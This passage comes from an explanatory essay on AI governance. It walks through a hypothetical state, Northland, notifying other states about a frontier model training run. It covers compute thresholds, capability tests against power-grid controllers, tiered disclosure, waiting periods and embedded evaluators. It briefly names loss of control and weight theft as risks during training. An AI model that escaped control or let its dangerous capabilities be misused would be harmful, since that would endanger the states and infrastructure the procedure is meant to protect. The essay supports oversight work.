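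### Training, internal use or release?

Both companies made the cryptographic discoveries with unreleased models, so a rule that applied only to release would not have covered them. If the rule applied only before training, it would require an assessment before anyone knew what the model could do.

The dangers differ between training, internal use and release. During training, the main concerns are theft and loss of control. During internal use, a company may also rely on the model for months, including to build its successor, before outsiders know it exists. California's reporting duty and Amodei's waiting period both address internal use. Release exposes everyone to misuse, and publishing the weights makes that exposure permanent.

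A full assessment is probably most useful after testing and before wide internal use, when the evidence exists and the company can still contain the model. Notice of a planned training run should come before training starts, while another state can still influence the run's size, location and security.

### One training run from plan to release

Suppose the Northland company from the previous section plans a 90-day training run on 100,000 chips in Eastland and Westland. Each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, so the run will total about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. It will pass the EU's threshold on the third day and California's on the twenty-ninth.

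Compute is a convenient trigger for notification because the company can calculate it before training begins. But it is a poor measure of danger. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a developer could train an equally capable model two years later with about 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which is below California's threshold. Northland therefore also requires notice of any smaller model that does markedly better on dangerous tasks than those it has already assessed.

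Before training, the company prepares an assessment describing the model's purpose, size and expected abilities, how it will protect the weights, and what would make it stop. The company also considers alternatives, such as a smaller run or leaving research on dangerous viruses out of the training data.

After training, the company adds test results. In 200 simulated attacks on power-grid controllers, its previous model succeeded 6 times. The new model succeeded 50 times without safeguards and 4 times with them. With safeguards, the new model is less dangerous than the previous one, but only while the safeguards work and nobody steals the weights.

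The assessors put the yearly chance of a disastrous attack abroad between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. If such an attack would cost €20 billion, the average yearly loss is between €2 million and €200 million. Northland doesn't need a precise figure to decide whether to notify, because the 2001 articles cover even a low probability of disastrous harm. The range is arguably too wide to base the permit decision on, so Northland can give more weight to what it can measure, such as the test results and the security of the data centres, but it must explain its assumptions about the rest.

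**Addressees.** Northland sends different recipients different amounts of detail:

| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Northland's regulator | The full assessment and access to the model |
| Eastland and Westland | The schedule, the security plan and the tasks each must perform |
| States that use the vulnerable controllers | The controller types, the success rates and protective measures |
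| All other states, through an international body | A summary of the risks, the safeguards and a contact point |

Northland may not know which countries use the controllers, so the summary lists the types of equipment tested. Southland recognizes a type it uses and asks for the details. Because a state that wants to attack Southland could make the same request, Northland asks for evidence that the requesting state uses the equipment, and it leaves the method of attack out of the details it shares.

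The 2001 articles allow up to six months for a reply. How much this delays the company depends on when the wait begins. Suppose the company has its plan ready on day 0 and its chips on day 60, and needs 30 days for testing after the 90-day run.

| Waiting rule | Training starts | Earliest release |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | Day 60 | Day 180 |
| Six months before training | Day 180 | Day 300 |
| Six months after testing | Day 60 | Day 360 |
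| 60 days before training and 60 days after testing | Day 60 | Day 240 |

Anthropic released its Opus 4 model in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, and by late 2026 some developers were releasing models only weeks apart. If Northland's competitors released one every eight weeks, three would appear during a six-month wait, and the company's model might be out of date before anyone could use it.

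The last option in the table delays release by only 60 days, because the first reply period runs while the company waits for its chips. Northland could also save time by covering several models in one assessment. Many releases are small improvements, and the company would need to notify again only if a model went beyond the abilities described in that assessment. The assessment at Temelín handled undecided reactor designs in a similar way.

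**Consultation.** Southland receives the test results on day 180. It has 400 substations with the vulnerable controllers and can repair ten a day. If its engineers start immediately, they will finish on day 220, 20 days before the earliest release. Southland asks the company to block questions about these controllers and to lend it the model to look for other flaws. Northland agrees to both. Northland considers Southland's further request to cancel the release but refuses it.

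**Decision.** Northland lets the company use the model internally and serve customers from its own data centres. It forbids the company to publish the weights without a new assessment, because the tests showed how much the model's safety depends on the safeguards. Northland then sends the other states its decision and reasons.

Another country might stay out of the procedure and let its own company release a similar model on day 200. Northland's company would then lose customers while Southland gained little protection from the wait. This is a strong objection to long delays but a much weaker one to notice, because Southland needs to repair its substations whichever company's model an attacker uses. Northland could end the wait early if tests showed that a rival model with the same dangerous abilities was already available. An independent evaluator should confirm this, since the company would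 benefit from claiming it.

The company watches for attacks, repeats the tests whenever it changes the model, and tells Northland within 24 hours if the safeguards fail. Northland must then warn the states at risk.

Southland still has to trust that the reports are true. It could ask for a fact-finding commission, but setting one up could take months. Embedded evaluators, which Amodei has proposed, might be faster. If Northland allowed an evaluator to report serious problems to an international body as well as to Northland's regulator, Southland would not depend entirely on Northland. Governments would probably resist this for military models, and companies would want limits on what the evaluator could reveal.

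### Could Southland refuse the model?

Southland could pass a law requiring foreign companies to get its approval before offering a powerful model to users there. This would resemble the rule for importing modified seed, and it would not stop the companies from operating elsewhere. The EU already makes companies meet certain conditions, although the AI Act does not generally require them to get the Commission's consent before release.

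Such a law would work best against harm that arises when people in Southland use the model, such as bad medical advice. Southland could enforce it against a company with local customers and bank accounts, but not easily against anonymous copies of published weights. The law would do little to protect the power grid, because an attacker could use the model from Eastland whether or not Southland had approved it.
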